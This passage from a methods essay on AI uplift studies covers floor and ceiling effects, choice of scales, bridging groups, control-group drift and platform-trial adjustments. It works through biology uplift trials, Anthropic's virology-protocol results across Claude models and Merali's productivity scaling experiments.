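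Hong and colleagues estimated that the ratio of success rates for a typical laboratory task was 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The computer-based result is an odds ratio with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so the published intervals narrowly miss each other. With a control accuracy of 5%, however, the computer-based interval converts to a ratio of success rates between about 2.4 and 5.3, which overlaps slightly with the laboratory interval.

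The choice of scale can change which test seems to show the most uplift. The table below uses Zhang's scores on three of the tests, with each score treated as a success rate.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| One coding problem | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 | 17.5 |

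The virology test has the smallest difference but the largest ratio. The paper calls the roughly fourfold gain on the pathogen test the most extreme case, although its virology scores give a larger ratio. The coding problem shows how much an odds ratio can differ from an ordinary ratio when success is common. Its figures are also fragile, because only about 15 people attempted each problem. The scores are consistent with 7 successes among 9 people with AI and 1 among 6 without it. One more success in the control group would have halved the ratio of success rates.

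Marking rules also change the size of the reported effect. On three of the eight tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and the main score gave no credit for a partly correct selection. Suppose a list has five statements, and AI raises a person's chance of judging each one correctly from 60% to 75%. If the five judgements are independent, the chance of getting them all right rises from about 8% (0.6⁵) to about 24% (0.75⁵). The score roughly triples, although people are only 1.25 times as likely to judge each statement correctly. Zhang's team also counted how many selections a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer, and the AI group did better on that measure as well.

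### Why both results can be right

Better models don't explain the larger effect in the computer-based study. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through that study, and only 11% of participants used it. The laboratory participants had it from the start and also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. The models they used ran without safety classifiers, while some models in the computer-based study refused requests.

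The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. A participant in the computer-based study could improve her score just by submitting an answer or program that the model wrote. A participant in the laboratory trial had to carry out the model's advice by hand and judge whether it had worked. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Manual skill is only part of the explanation. One laboratory task also required participants to analyse DNA sequences and choose materials, and Hong and colleagues report that the models often got these steps wrong. Even for text-based work, a high score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee useful advice on another.

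The participants also differed. Half of those in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, which may have helped them manage without AI. Most of the ten people who answered the computer-based study's written and multiple-choice questions had no scientific training. Each of them alternated between working with and without AI, so the results depend heavily on what they were like. Some participants in that study had also tested language models or written prompts professionally. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that experience with AI changed its effect, but they could check this on only one task.

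The computer-based study found large uplift on most tests but none on its longest problem, which took up to 13 hours. Participants scored 53% on that problem with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone, including the control group, the published paper on which the problem was based, and they suspect that this changed the task from searching for information to reading a paper.

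The laboratory trial didn't show that AI has no effect. Only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the sequence. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

When almost everyone fails a task, even a useful AI may produce no visible uplift, which is called a floor effect. In the laboratory trial, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, one of the three tasks in the core sequence. If that ratio, about 1.25, is AI's true effect on the task, AI doesn't affect the other two tasks, and success at each task is independent, then completion of the whole sequence would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. In a group of 76, that means about six people instead of five, a difference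 too small to distinguish from chance.

The difficulty of a task is hard to predict. Before the results came out, subject experts and experienced forecasters estimated that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Because so few people in the control group completed it, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it.

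A task can also be too easy, which produces a ceiling effect. In the small Los Alamos trial, most people in both groups eventually completed the task. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the task had "low resolving power" and recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Since such tasks are hard to find, they suggest making a realistic task harder by limiting the time or leaving some supplies incomplete or mislabelled. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows the risk in this advice, because almost nobody in either the control group or the AI group completed the sequence.

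Ceiling effects matter most when researchers compare models. Suppose an old model multiplies the odds of success on any task by 4, and a new model multiplies them by another 4.

| Task | No AI | Old model | New model | New model's gain over old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 94% | 98% | 4 points |
| Medium | 20% | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Hard | 1% | 4% | 14% | 10 points |

The new model improves on the old one by the same amount in every row, but a study using the easy task would find almost no progress, and detecting a 4-point gain would take far more people than most trials have. The medium task shows the largest gain, but only for these two models. A third model that improved by the same amount again would raise the success rate on the medium task from 80% to 94%, a gain of only 14 points.

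An old task can make progress appear to slow down when participants' scores are already close to the maximum. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to check for floor and ceiling effects in a pilot. A pilot with today's model can't rule out a ceiling effect with the next one, so a task meant for several generations of models should look too hard at first.

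### Scoring progress step by step

Researchers can also give credit for partial progress, which makes a hard task more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of their five tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they seem because the steps within a task follow one another. A group that is ahead at the first step is likely to stay ahead at later ones, so one early advantage could account for its lead at most of the steps in a task. A group can also get further without being more likely to finish. In one task, the AI group's lead had disappeared by the final step.

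The estimate of 1.4 came from a different analysis of the same trial. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability, and used it to predict the effect on a new task of the same kind. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI would help. The team designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a replacement for the planned result.

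Scoring each step separately can also mislead if only people who complete one step can attempt the next. At Los Alamos, four of five people without AI and all five with it completed the first day's work. On the second day, one of the remaining four without AI and three of the five with it succeeded. Everyone left succeeded on the third day, so a score for that day alone would be 100% in both groups and show no uplift. But only one person without AI had got that far, and that person was probably among the most capable. The people left on the third day were therefore not comparable in the way the randomly assigned original groups were.

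Romero-Severson and colleagues propose dividing a task into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one. Researchers would have to give everyone a suitable starting point for each segment. The comparison would then stay fair, and the results would show where AI helps. But participants wouldn't have to build on their own imperfect work from earlier segments, so good scores on every segment wouldn't prove that a beginner could complete the whole task. Hong and colleagues give a similar warning about their own trial, which supplied the laboratory and materials and separated work that a real project would have to combine.

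Researchers can reasonably use step scores to compare models and completion of the whole task to judge risk. They should define the steps in advance, and a later study would have to use the same steps.

### Speed, quality and completion

An AI can improve one outcome without improving another. In the laboratory trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average and in fewer attempts. The difference in eventual success rates, 69% compared with 55%, was less certain (p = 0.059). The AI group also submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

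When AI helps people work faster, a trial's deadline determines how much that raises the completion rate. Suppose 20% of the control group and 45% of the AI group finish a task within four weeks, and 60% and 65% finish within eight. A four-week trial would show an uplift of 25 percentage points, while an eight-week trial with the same people and AI would show 5. The four-week result is more relevant to a company with a deadline, and the eight-week result to an attacker who has time to wait.

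The reported effect also depends on which participants the researchers count. When Hong and colleagues count only the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, success at growing cells rises to 80% with AI and 63% without it. The uplift grows from about 14 percentage points to 17, and the p-value falls to 0.025. Counting only regular attendees gives a better idea of what persistent users can do, but AI could have affected who kept attending.

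AI may improve one aspect of quality while worsening another. In Zhang's study, answers written with AI were more accurate, but also about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. If the team had scored only clarity, AI would have appeared to make people's answers worse. Time is also hard to compare, especially when people do other work while an AI agent runs.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing one main outcome before the trial, or a combination of outcomes with fixed weights, and reporting whether people traded quality for speed. Choosing beforehand stops researchers from picking the most impressive outcome afterwards. Two studies that follow this advice may still be impossible to compare if the main outcome is speed in one and accuracy in the other. A team that wants to compare models over time should therefore report all three outcomes, even if only one is its main result.

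### Why replacing a task breaks a series

Researchers eventually have to replace tasks that have become too easy. Suppose a team tests the old model from the earlier table on the medium task and finds an uplift of 30 points (50% compared with 20%). It then tests the new model on the hard task and finds an uplift of 13 points (14% compared with 1%). Uplift seems to have more than halved, although the model has improved. But the ratio of the two rates rises from 2.5 to about 14, which greatly exaggerates the improvement.

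The rise in the odds ratio from 4 to 16 is correct only because the example assumes that a model multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. This assumption doesn't hold for real tasks. In Zhang's study, much the same set of models gave an odds ratio of about 6 on the pathogen test, about 17 on one coding problem, and no gain on the longest problem. Choosing the right scale is therefore not enough to make results from different tasks comparable.

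Changing how a task is marked can make results hard to compare over time, just as changing the task can. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They did this before learning which results came from which group, so the change couldn't favour the AI. But a team that repeated the trial with the original pass mark would find a lower success rate in both groups. *Principles and Guidelines* advises against changing measures during a study, and asks researchers who must do so to report results under both the old and new rules.

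### Shared task libraries

One proposed solution is a library of standard tasks that different teams can use. Paskov and colleagues list such libraries among the solutions from their interviews and link them to four of the ten groups of problems that experts described. To make scores comparable, a library would need to specify each task's time limit, materials, marking rules and main outcome. It should also include tasks at several levels of difficulty, so that some still distinguish between models after others have become too easy.

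Sharing tasks is easier for written tests than for laboratory work. Experts told McCaslin and colleagues that people can often reach the same laboratory result by different methods. A team may be unable to provide the equipment for every method, so two laboratories could follow the same task description and still give their participants different problems. Sharing tasks also doesn't keep the participants or the control condition the same across studies.

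A serious objection to shared tasks is that they favour whatever is easy to measure. Multiple-choice questions are easier to copy and quicker to mark than an eight-week laboratory trial, so they would probably make up most of a shared task library. Many of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered purely computer-based or written tasks highly dubious substitutes for realistic threats. Expert N, who was working on a cybersecurity study, told Paskov and colleagues that even purpose-built practice environments might not be realistic enough. If the two biology studies of 2026 are typical, AI helps most on the tasks that are easiest to share, so a library of them would exaggerate AI's practical value.

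Popular tasks may also leak into models' training data. Suppose an AI group scores 40% on a set of 100 questions. The next model is no more capable in general, but its training data included the answers to 20 of the questions, so the AI group now scores 95% on those and still 40% on the rest. Its overall score rises to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 95, or 51%. If the control group can't find the answers, uplift rises by 11 points. If the answers are also on the open web, the control group's score may rise too, and the effect on uplift is harder to predict.

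The usual response to leaks is to restrict access. A task library could publish a few examples and share the rest only with vetted teams. Zhang's study used some private tests, gave every test a code name and kept most of the correct answers from the researchers who dealt with participants. Restricting access would probably slow leaks but can't prevent them completely, because participants type or paste the questions into an AI. Unless the researchers run the model themselves, the questions reach the developer's servers, so the library would also need the developer to agree not to train on those conversations.

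Keeping a multiple-choice question private does not make it more realistic. Shared tasks are most useful for comparing how much different models help people under fixed conditions. A study of actual risk still needs tasks designed around a particular threat, even if other researchers can't reuse them.

### Reporting standards and restricted disclosure

If studies use different tasks, readers at least need to know how the tasks differ. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for automated tests. Under these criteria, developers should state how many questions a test had, how they marked the answers, what results would have changed their conclusions, and whether they checked for leaks into the training data. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it meets only at the minimum level. McCaslin and colleagues consider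 a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets all 28.

STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a poor test can get full marks. It doesn't set criteria for uplift studies, but an appendix offers preliminary advice, including that researchers explain how they chose the task and which effects their sample was too small to detect.

*Principles and Guidelines*, written for randomized trials, addresses comparison more directly. It calls for reporting each effect in its original units, such as percentage points or minutes, along with a standardized effect size, a confidence interval and an exact p-value. It also calls for the average, the spread and the number of people in each group, which other researchers need in order to combine studies. These rules would make a figure like 4.16 much harder to misread, because the two success rates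 and the name of the scale would appear beside it.

A common standardized effect size divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If AI adds 10 points to the average score, the effect is 0.5 where the standard deviation is 20 points and 1.0 where it is 10. A study of very similar people can therefore report twice the standardized effect of a study of varied people, even if AI adds the same number of points in both. Readers can see this if the studies also report the difference in points.

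The guidelines also set a stricter p-value threshold for new claims about AI, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The faster cell growth in the laboratory trial, with a p-value of 0.02, would not count as established under that threshold. The guidelines draw on long-established practice in other fields, but their authors call them a starting point for a standard and say that nobody has yet checked whether following them improves AI studies.

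The two documents give different advice on secrecy. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers publish all their instructions, marking schemes and prompts, along with anonymized data on each participant. Publishing this material could help an attacker if the trial involves dangerous biology, and could help the answers leak for any shared task. McCaslin and colleagues instead let developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

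A developer that keeps its tasks secret could follow both approaches in part. It could publish the success rates, group sizes, time limits and one edited example, and give the full tasks and marking scheme to the third party. Readers could then calculate the uplift on any scale. They would still depend on the third party to say whether a later study's tasks were equally hard, so the third party's statement would have to cover difficulty as well as the accuracy of the developer's reported results.

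## Linking a new study to an old one through shared groups

A later study can use the same task and marking scheme as an earlier one but differ in its participants, deadlines and tools. In its virology protocol trials, for example, Anthropic has given much the same task to scientists using several generations of Claude. Few developers have a comparable series. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of seven AI companies, listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic.

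The participants are PhD-level scientists who write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus but do no laboratory work. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme, which lists 18 critical failures. Any one of them would make the whole procedure fail, so fewer is better.

| Model | People with the model | Days allowed | Mean critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
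| Claude Opus 4 | not stated | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

From Opus 4.5 on, everyone had 16 hours of working time to spread over the days allowed.

### A newer model with a worse score

People using Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may really be worse at this task. Automated tests don't rule that out. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 scored slightly below Opus 4.5 on two long virology tasks but above it on questions about creative biology. In a separate trial where biologists designed new laboratory workflows, the groups using the two models did not differ significantly.

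Chance could also explain the result. The ten people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, but the best had 2, so the standard deviation of individual results must have been at least 1.6. If results in the Opus 4.5 group varied as much, the difference between the two averages would have a 95% margin of error of at least 1.4 failures, which is more than the observed difference of 1.0.

The third possibility is the extra day before the deadline, which Anthropic warns may account for some of the differences. People with four days had the same 16 working hours as people with three, but more time between sessions to notice mistakes.

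The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance. A gap of 2.3 failures would exceed the 95% margin if the standard deviation was below about 2.7. Both groups had three days, so the time limit doesn't explain the gap. Refusals probably don't either, because Anthropic ran its uplift trials of both models on helpful-only versions. But the two groups probably did the task at different times.

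### Which groups worked at the same time

The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, presents results for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and an internet-only control group of six people together, which makes them look like three groups from one randomized trial. But the Opus 4.6 group almost certainly finished before anyone could start the task with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already published the Opus 4.6 average of 6.6 in February 2026, and an early version of Mythos Preview first became available inside the company on 24 February.

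Anthropic doesn't say when the six control participants worked. They may be the control group from the Opus 4.6 trial, in which case the Mythos Preview group had no control group of its own. Or Anthropic may have recruited them for the Mythos Preview trial, in which case the card leaves out the Opus 4.6 trial's control group. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, but how far random assignment supports that comparison depends on which of these is true.

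The Opus 4.5 trial was separate, with 11 control participants, and Anthropic includes its result "for comparison".

### Comparing each model with its own control group

Anthropic first dealt with the changing conditions by dividing each group's score by its own control group's score. The graders counted critical failures and also awarded points, which Anthropic reports as a score between 0 and 1. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports average scores of 0.668 for people with Opus 4.5 (an uplift of 1.97 times the control score), 0.498 with Opus 4 (1.82 times) and 0.403 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 (1.32 times).

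Those ratios imply control scores of about 0.34, 0.27 and 0.31. The control group in the Opus 4.5 trial scored higher than the one in the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic attributes this to the group having four days instead of two. Comparing the AI groups directly would therefore have credited Opus 4.5 with some of the benefit of the extra time.

Dividing by the control score corrects for this only if extra time raises both groups' scores by the same proportion. People with AI might use two more days to check the model's answers, while people without it might run out of useful things to look up. The ratio would then still partly reflect the deadline.

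The ratios also depend on how the work is graded. In the next card, Anthropic gives the Opus 4.5 group's score as 0.61 instead of 0.668, and its critical failures as 5.6 instead of 5.8. Anthropic doesn't explain the change in its account of the trial. If the control group's score stayed at 0.34, the uplift from Opus 4.5 would fall from 1.97 to about 1.80, slightly below the figure for Opus 4. Regrading may have changed the control score too, so the actual drop could be smaller.

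Anthropic also changed its threshold for concern. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it had decided to treat an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, as an important sign of increasing capability. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the uplift threshold. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the critical-failure threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the obstacles people would face in a laboratory. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the original threshold but was far from meeting the new one. The stricter threshold is defensible because a single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, but readers who look only at whether each model met the threshold would miss the improvement.

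### How the trials changed from model to model

Anthropic has often replaced its human trials or left them out, as eight of its system cards show.

| Model | Human trials and exercises |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon, with 8 to 10 people per group and up to two days |
| Opus 4.5 | Virology protocol |
| Opus 4.6 | Virology protocol; creative biology, with 20 biologists |
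| Mythos Preview | Virology protocol; attack scenarios, with ten people working individually |
| Opus 4.8 | None |
| Mythos 5 | Attack scenarios, with five teams of three; a chemistry trial; a crop-disease exercise |
| Opus 5 | None |
| Mythos 5.1 | The crop-disease exercise again |

Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 only with automated evaluations because it judged the model no more capable in this area than Mythos Preview. It did the same for Opus 5, which it judged weaker overall than Mythos 5 in biology and chemistry. Skipping the human trial saves money and experts' time where a trial is unlikely to change a decision. But it also introduces a selection effect, because only the models Anthropic expects to be most capable get a human trial.

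When Anthropic next tested a more capable model, Mythos 5, it dropped the virology protocol task. It kept the attack-scenario trial but used teams that each combined a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. If those teams did better than the individuals who had used Mythos Preview, the new model, the extra teammates or both could explain the improvement.

The crop-disease exercise gave different results with two models even though the task stayed the same. Biologists paired with experts in using language models had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each biologist was either a plant-disease specialist or a general microbiologist. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist pairs scored slightly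 higher than the three generalist pairs, although graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. The newer model may have helped generalists less, or the second set of specialists may have been better. Giving some of the new pairs Mythos 5 would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### What a bridging group adds

A bridging group is a group in a new study that repeats a condition from an old one. Suppose 40% of people with an old model complete a task in one study, and 55% of people with a new model complete it in a later study. The new model seems to have added 15 percentage points. Now suppose the second team also gave the old model to some randomly chosen participants, and 48% of them succeeded.

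| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | not tested | 55% |

The old model's success rate rose by 8 points although the model had not changed, so those 8 points are drift. The new model did 7 points better than the old one when people of the same kind used both under the same conditions. The apparent gain therefore splits into

$$55 - 40 = (48 - 40) + (55 - 48) = 8 + 7$$

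The bridging group measures the total drift but doesn't identify its cause. The 7 points also apply only to the second study's participants and conditions.

The bridging group must use the same version of the old model, with the same filters and tools. Outside researchers can get this setup only while the developer offers it. Anthropic keeps its models' weights, so it could more easily have added such a group to its virology trials.

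For example, when Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, it could have recruited ten more scientists and randomly assigned ten of the participants to use Opus 4.5 with the same three-day deadline. That would have taken another 160 hours of expert time. If the new Opus 4.5 group had averaged 7.0 failures instead of the original 5.6, drift would have accounted for 1.4 failures, and Opus 4.6, at 6.6, would have looked slightly better than Opus 4.5. If the group had averaged 5.6 again, the deadline would have been a much less likely explanation for Opus 4.6's higher failure count. Groups of ten would still have left a wide margin of error.

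The 7-point estimate uses only the second study, so a small first study doesn't limit its precision as it would in a comparison of two separate trials. But with 100 people per group, the estimates of drift and of the new model's contribution would each have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point improvement, the team would need about 800 people in each of the second study's two groups.

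### Linking more than two studies

Bridging groups can connect a series of models. If each study tests a new model alongside its predecessor, researchers can add up the improvements to estimate the total gain since the first model. The errors also accumulate, so if each improvement has a margin of error of 6 points, the total over four upgrades has a margin of 12 points, because independent margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

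Researchers could instead use the same old model for the bridging group in every study. Any two newer models would then be only two comparisons apart, no matter how many studies came between them, and the margin would be about 8.5 points. An open-weight model would work well because no company can withdraw it. But people who are used to much better AI may eventually use the old model badly or lose patience with it, which would make newer models seem to have improved more than they had.

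Both methods assume that an improvement measured in one study also applies to the participants in the next. If a model adds 4 points for beginners and 12 for experienced users, a series of studies that starts with beginners and ends with experienced users will add up to a total gain that no single population would get.

### When researchers can reuse an old control group

Medical researchers have long reused old control groups, partly so that fewer patients have to go without a promising treatment. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for combining an old control group with a new one:

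- Both groups received the same, precisely defined treatment.
- The old study was recent and used the same rules for admitting patients.
- Researchers assessed the results in the same way.
- The patients were similar in the characteristics that matter most.
- The same organization ran both studies, with largely the same investigators.
- Nothing else gives reason to expect different results.

Anthropic's control groups of 11 and 6 people would meet the fifth condition, at least with respect to the organization. They would fail the first, because one group had four days and the other had three. Ordinary internet access is also a poorly defined treatment. Anthropic says it measures biological uplift relative to the tools of 2023, but an internet-only group in 2026 has newer tools unless the researchers restrict them.

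Anthropic did not combine the two groups. Combining them would have made the control average's margin of error about 40% narrower, because the average would have covered 17 people instead of 6. But if the extra day had reduced the first group's failures by 2 on average, the combined average would have been 1.3 failures too low (11/17 × 2) for people given three days, which would have made the AI look less useful.

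Testing whether the old and new control groups differ, and combining them only if they don't, works badly when the groups are small. Combining them increases expected squared error once the true difference exceeds the standard error of the observed difference. A standard statistical test would detect a difference of that size only about one time in six, so researchers would usually find no significant difference and combine groups they should have kept apart.

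Medical statisticians sometimes compromise by giving old participants less weight than new ones. If each of the 11 old participants counted as 0.3 of a person, the error in the example would fall from 1.3 failures to about 0.7, and the estimate would still be somewhat more precise than one from the 6 new participants alone. Some methods reduce the weight automatically when the old and new results disagree, but 6 new participants provide little evidence of whether they do.

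### How platform trials adjust for time

A platform trial is a long-running medical trial in which researchers can add new treatments and drop old ones while they keep recruiting people to a shared control group. The same design would suit uplift studies, because AI models are also released and withdrawn at different times.

Patients who joined a trial's control group before a treatment became available are called non-concurrent controls. They had no chance of receiving the treatment, so random assignment doesn't make them comparable with the patients who received it. For example, in June 2020 the British Covid-19 trial RECOVERY found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen, and doctors soon made it part of ordinary care. Later control patients therefore had better treatment than earlier ones. Comparing patients on a drug added later with the early control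 patients would have attributed some of dexamethasone's benefit to the new drug.

The safest approach is to compare each treatment only with concurrent controls, who joined while it was available. Researchers who also want to use older data can divide the trial into periods, with a new one starting whenever a treatment joins or leaves, and fit a statistical model such as

$$E[Y] = \mu + \tau_t + \theta_g$$

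Here $E[Y]$ is the expected result, $\mu$ is the control group's result in the first period, $\tau_t$ is the shift between the first period and period $t$, and $\theta_g$ is the effect of being in group $g$. The shift $\tau_t$ is the same for every group.

Suppose the two studies in the earlier example also had control groups that worked without AI, with success rates of 20% in the first study and 28% in the second. The drift would then be 8 points both with the old model and without AI.

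| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 20% | 28% |
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | not tested | 55% |

The second study gives a direct estimate of the new model's uplift, 55 − 28 = 27 points. The bridging group gives an indirect estimate, 7 + 20, which is also 27 points. The new model's result was 7 points above the old model's in the second study, and the old model's was 20 points above the control condition's in the first.

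If all five groups are the same size, the statistical model gives the direct estimate three times the weight of the indirect one. This reduces the variance by an eighth, as much as adding about 14% more people to the second study would. The benefit is modest and requires the researchers to assume that drift was the same for everyone.

### When drift affects groups differently

Equal drift is often a doubtful assumption in uplift studies. In the earlier example of a search engine that starts answering questions with AI, the control group's success rate rose from 20% to 30%, while the AI group's rose only from 40% to 41%. Suppose the AI group had the old model, and people with a new model now reach 48%.

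| What the second study repeats | New model's gain over the old one | New model's uplift over the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Control group only | 48 − (40 + 10) = −2 points | 48 − 30 = 18 points |
| Old model only | 48 − 41 = 7 points | 48 − (20 + 1) = 27 points |
| Both | 48 − 41 = 7 points | 48 − 30 = 18 points |

A team that repeated only the control group would estimate drift at 10 points and assume that the old model would now reach 50%. It would conclude that the new model was 2 points worse, although it is 7 points better. Subtracting each trial's own control result, a common way to compare uplift across studies, leads to the same mistake, because uplift falls from 20 points to 18.

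A team that repeated only the old model would correctly find the 7-point improvement. But it would estimate drift at 1 point, assume the control group would now reach 21%, and overstate the new model's uplift by 9 points. Researchers should therefore repeat the condition they want to compare the new model with. To learn whether its new model is more helpful than its last one, a developer needs a group using the last one, even if the study also has a control group.

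A team that repeats both conditions can also roughly check whether drift was equal in both. With 100 people in each of the four old and new groups, the 9-point difference between the two drifts would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. Finding no significant difference would therefore only weakly support using the old data.

Whether two groups drifted equally also depends on the scale used to measure the change. In the first bridging example, the old model's success rate rose from 40% to 48%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.38. Multiplying a control group's odds by the same amount would raise its success rate from 20% to about 26%, whereas adding 8 percentage points would raise it to 28%. Researchers who adjust for time have to choose between these scales, and with small groups they can seldom tell from their data which is right.

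Software developers are reluctant to work without AI, so the control group is harder to repeat than the groups that use AI. A team that can recruit only people who use AI can still measure how much each model improves on the last. But to estimate uplift over working without AI, it has to rely on an old control group and assume that everyone's results have changed by the same amount since then.

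## Testing many models at once on the same kind of participants

With a bridging group, researchers retest one old model in a new study. They can go further and test all the models they want to compare in a single trial. They recruit one set of people over a few weeks, randomly assign them to the models or to no AI, and give everyone the same tasks.

| Source of drift between separate trials | In one trial of many models |
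|---|---|
| Participants' knowledge and AI skill | Differ between models only by chance |
| Search engines and other ordinary tools | The same for everyone |
| Tasks, deadlines and marking | The same for everyone |
| Interface and instructions | The same, if the researchers build their own |
| Refusals and safety filters | Can still differ between models |
| Habits people learned on recent models | Can still put older models at a disadvantage |

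The design works only with old models that researchers can still get, and a dozen models leave few people for each. Researchers therefore seldom rely on comparing the models in pairs. They fit a line through all the results, with each model's release date or training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training it) on the horizontal axis. If the outcome is the time a task takes, the equation can be as simple as

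$$\log T = \alpha + \beta m$$

where $T$ is the time, $m$ is the model's release date in months after some starting point, and the logarithm is natural. Each month of progress multiplies the time by $e^{\beta}$. If tasks take 8% less time with each year of progress, then $e^{12\beta} = 0.92$, so $\beta = \ln(0.92)/12$, or about −0.007. To measure the effect of compute, researchers replace $m$ with the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and the slope then gives the effect of a tenfold increase.

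### Translators in 2024

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) applied this design to 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 short tasks translating English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one task without AI as a test of skill and then five more, either with one of 13 language models or without AI. Experienced translators graded the work.

Tasks took an average of 414 seconds with an AI model and 601 seconds without one. Among the models, each tenfold increase in training compute made translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. These estimates come from 1,392 of the 1,500 main tasks, apparently the ones done with AI, so they reflect only differences between models.

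The 12.3% saving is about 51 seconds of the 414-second average. Merali also ran the regression on the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to unusually slow tasks. That regression implies a saving of 8.9%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 15%.

Each tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 21.1% for translators who had been slower than the median on the first task, and by 4.9% for those who had been faster. The same 13 models would therefore seem to save about 8% per tenfold increase in a sample with 80% fast translators, and about 18% in a sample with 80% slow ones. Randomization makes the comparison between models fair, but the estimated gain from compute still depends on who takes part in the trial.

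### Consultants, analysts and managers in 2025

A second paper with the same main title, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), extended the design to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who used one of 13 models or no AI. About 90% of applicants failed the screening. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a report and interpreting the results of an experiment. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for good work.

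Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 15%. This comes from an estimated monthly coefficient of −0.0069, with a standard error of 0.0033.

The paper also reports that ten times more compute cut task time by 6.3%, but the coefficient of −0.0608 implies a reduction of 5.9%. The 6.3% is how much longer a task takes with a tenth of the compute. The estimate is too imprecise for this difference to matter. Its 95% interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more (p ≈ 0.31), so the experiment doesn't establish that more compute saved any time.

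On the logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase saved 8.9% in the first experiment and 5.9% in the second. This difference doesn't show that the benefits of scale are shrinking. It is less than half its standard error, and the two experiments had different professions, tasks and models, so comparing them reintroduces the drift that each avoided internally.

Merali used the two slopes from 2025 to divide progress into compute and better algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which at the estimated rate would cut task time by 4.8% annually. The remaining 3.5% of the 8.3% total is assigned to algorithms. The paper attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to algorithms in its summary, but 58% and 42% in its discussion. Both splits are very uncertain, because the interval for compute's contribution runs from below zero to more than the total gain.

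### What the group without AI does to the slope

The two slopes also come from different sets of people. The compute regression includes 316 AI users, while the release-date regression includes about 470 people, roughly a third of whom had no AI. Merali counts months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and codes the people without AI as month zero, as if they had used a very old model. The release-date slope therefore reflects the benefit of having any AI as well as the differences between models.

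Suppose a task takes 30 minutes without AI and 25 minutes with any of three models, released in months 10, 20 and 30. If a third of the participants have no AI and the rest are divided equally among the models, the regression gives a slope of −0.0061 a month. Task time would appear to fall by 7% a year, even though the newest model is no better than the oldest.

The actual bias in the 2025 result may be smaller. Access to any AI saved people about 143 seconds, or 9% of the control group's average of 1,600 seconds, and this saving was not statistically significant. If the models were arranged as in the example, a one-off saving of 9% would look like an improvement of 3.7% a year. By this rough calculation, the benefit of having any AI could account for nearly half of the published 8%.

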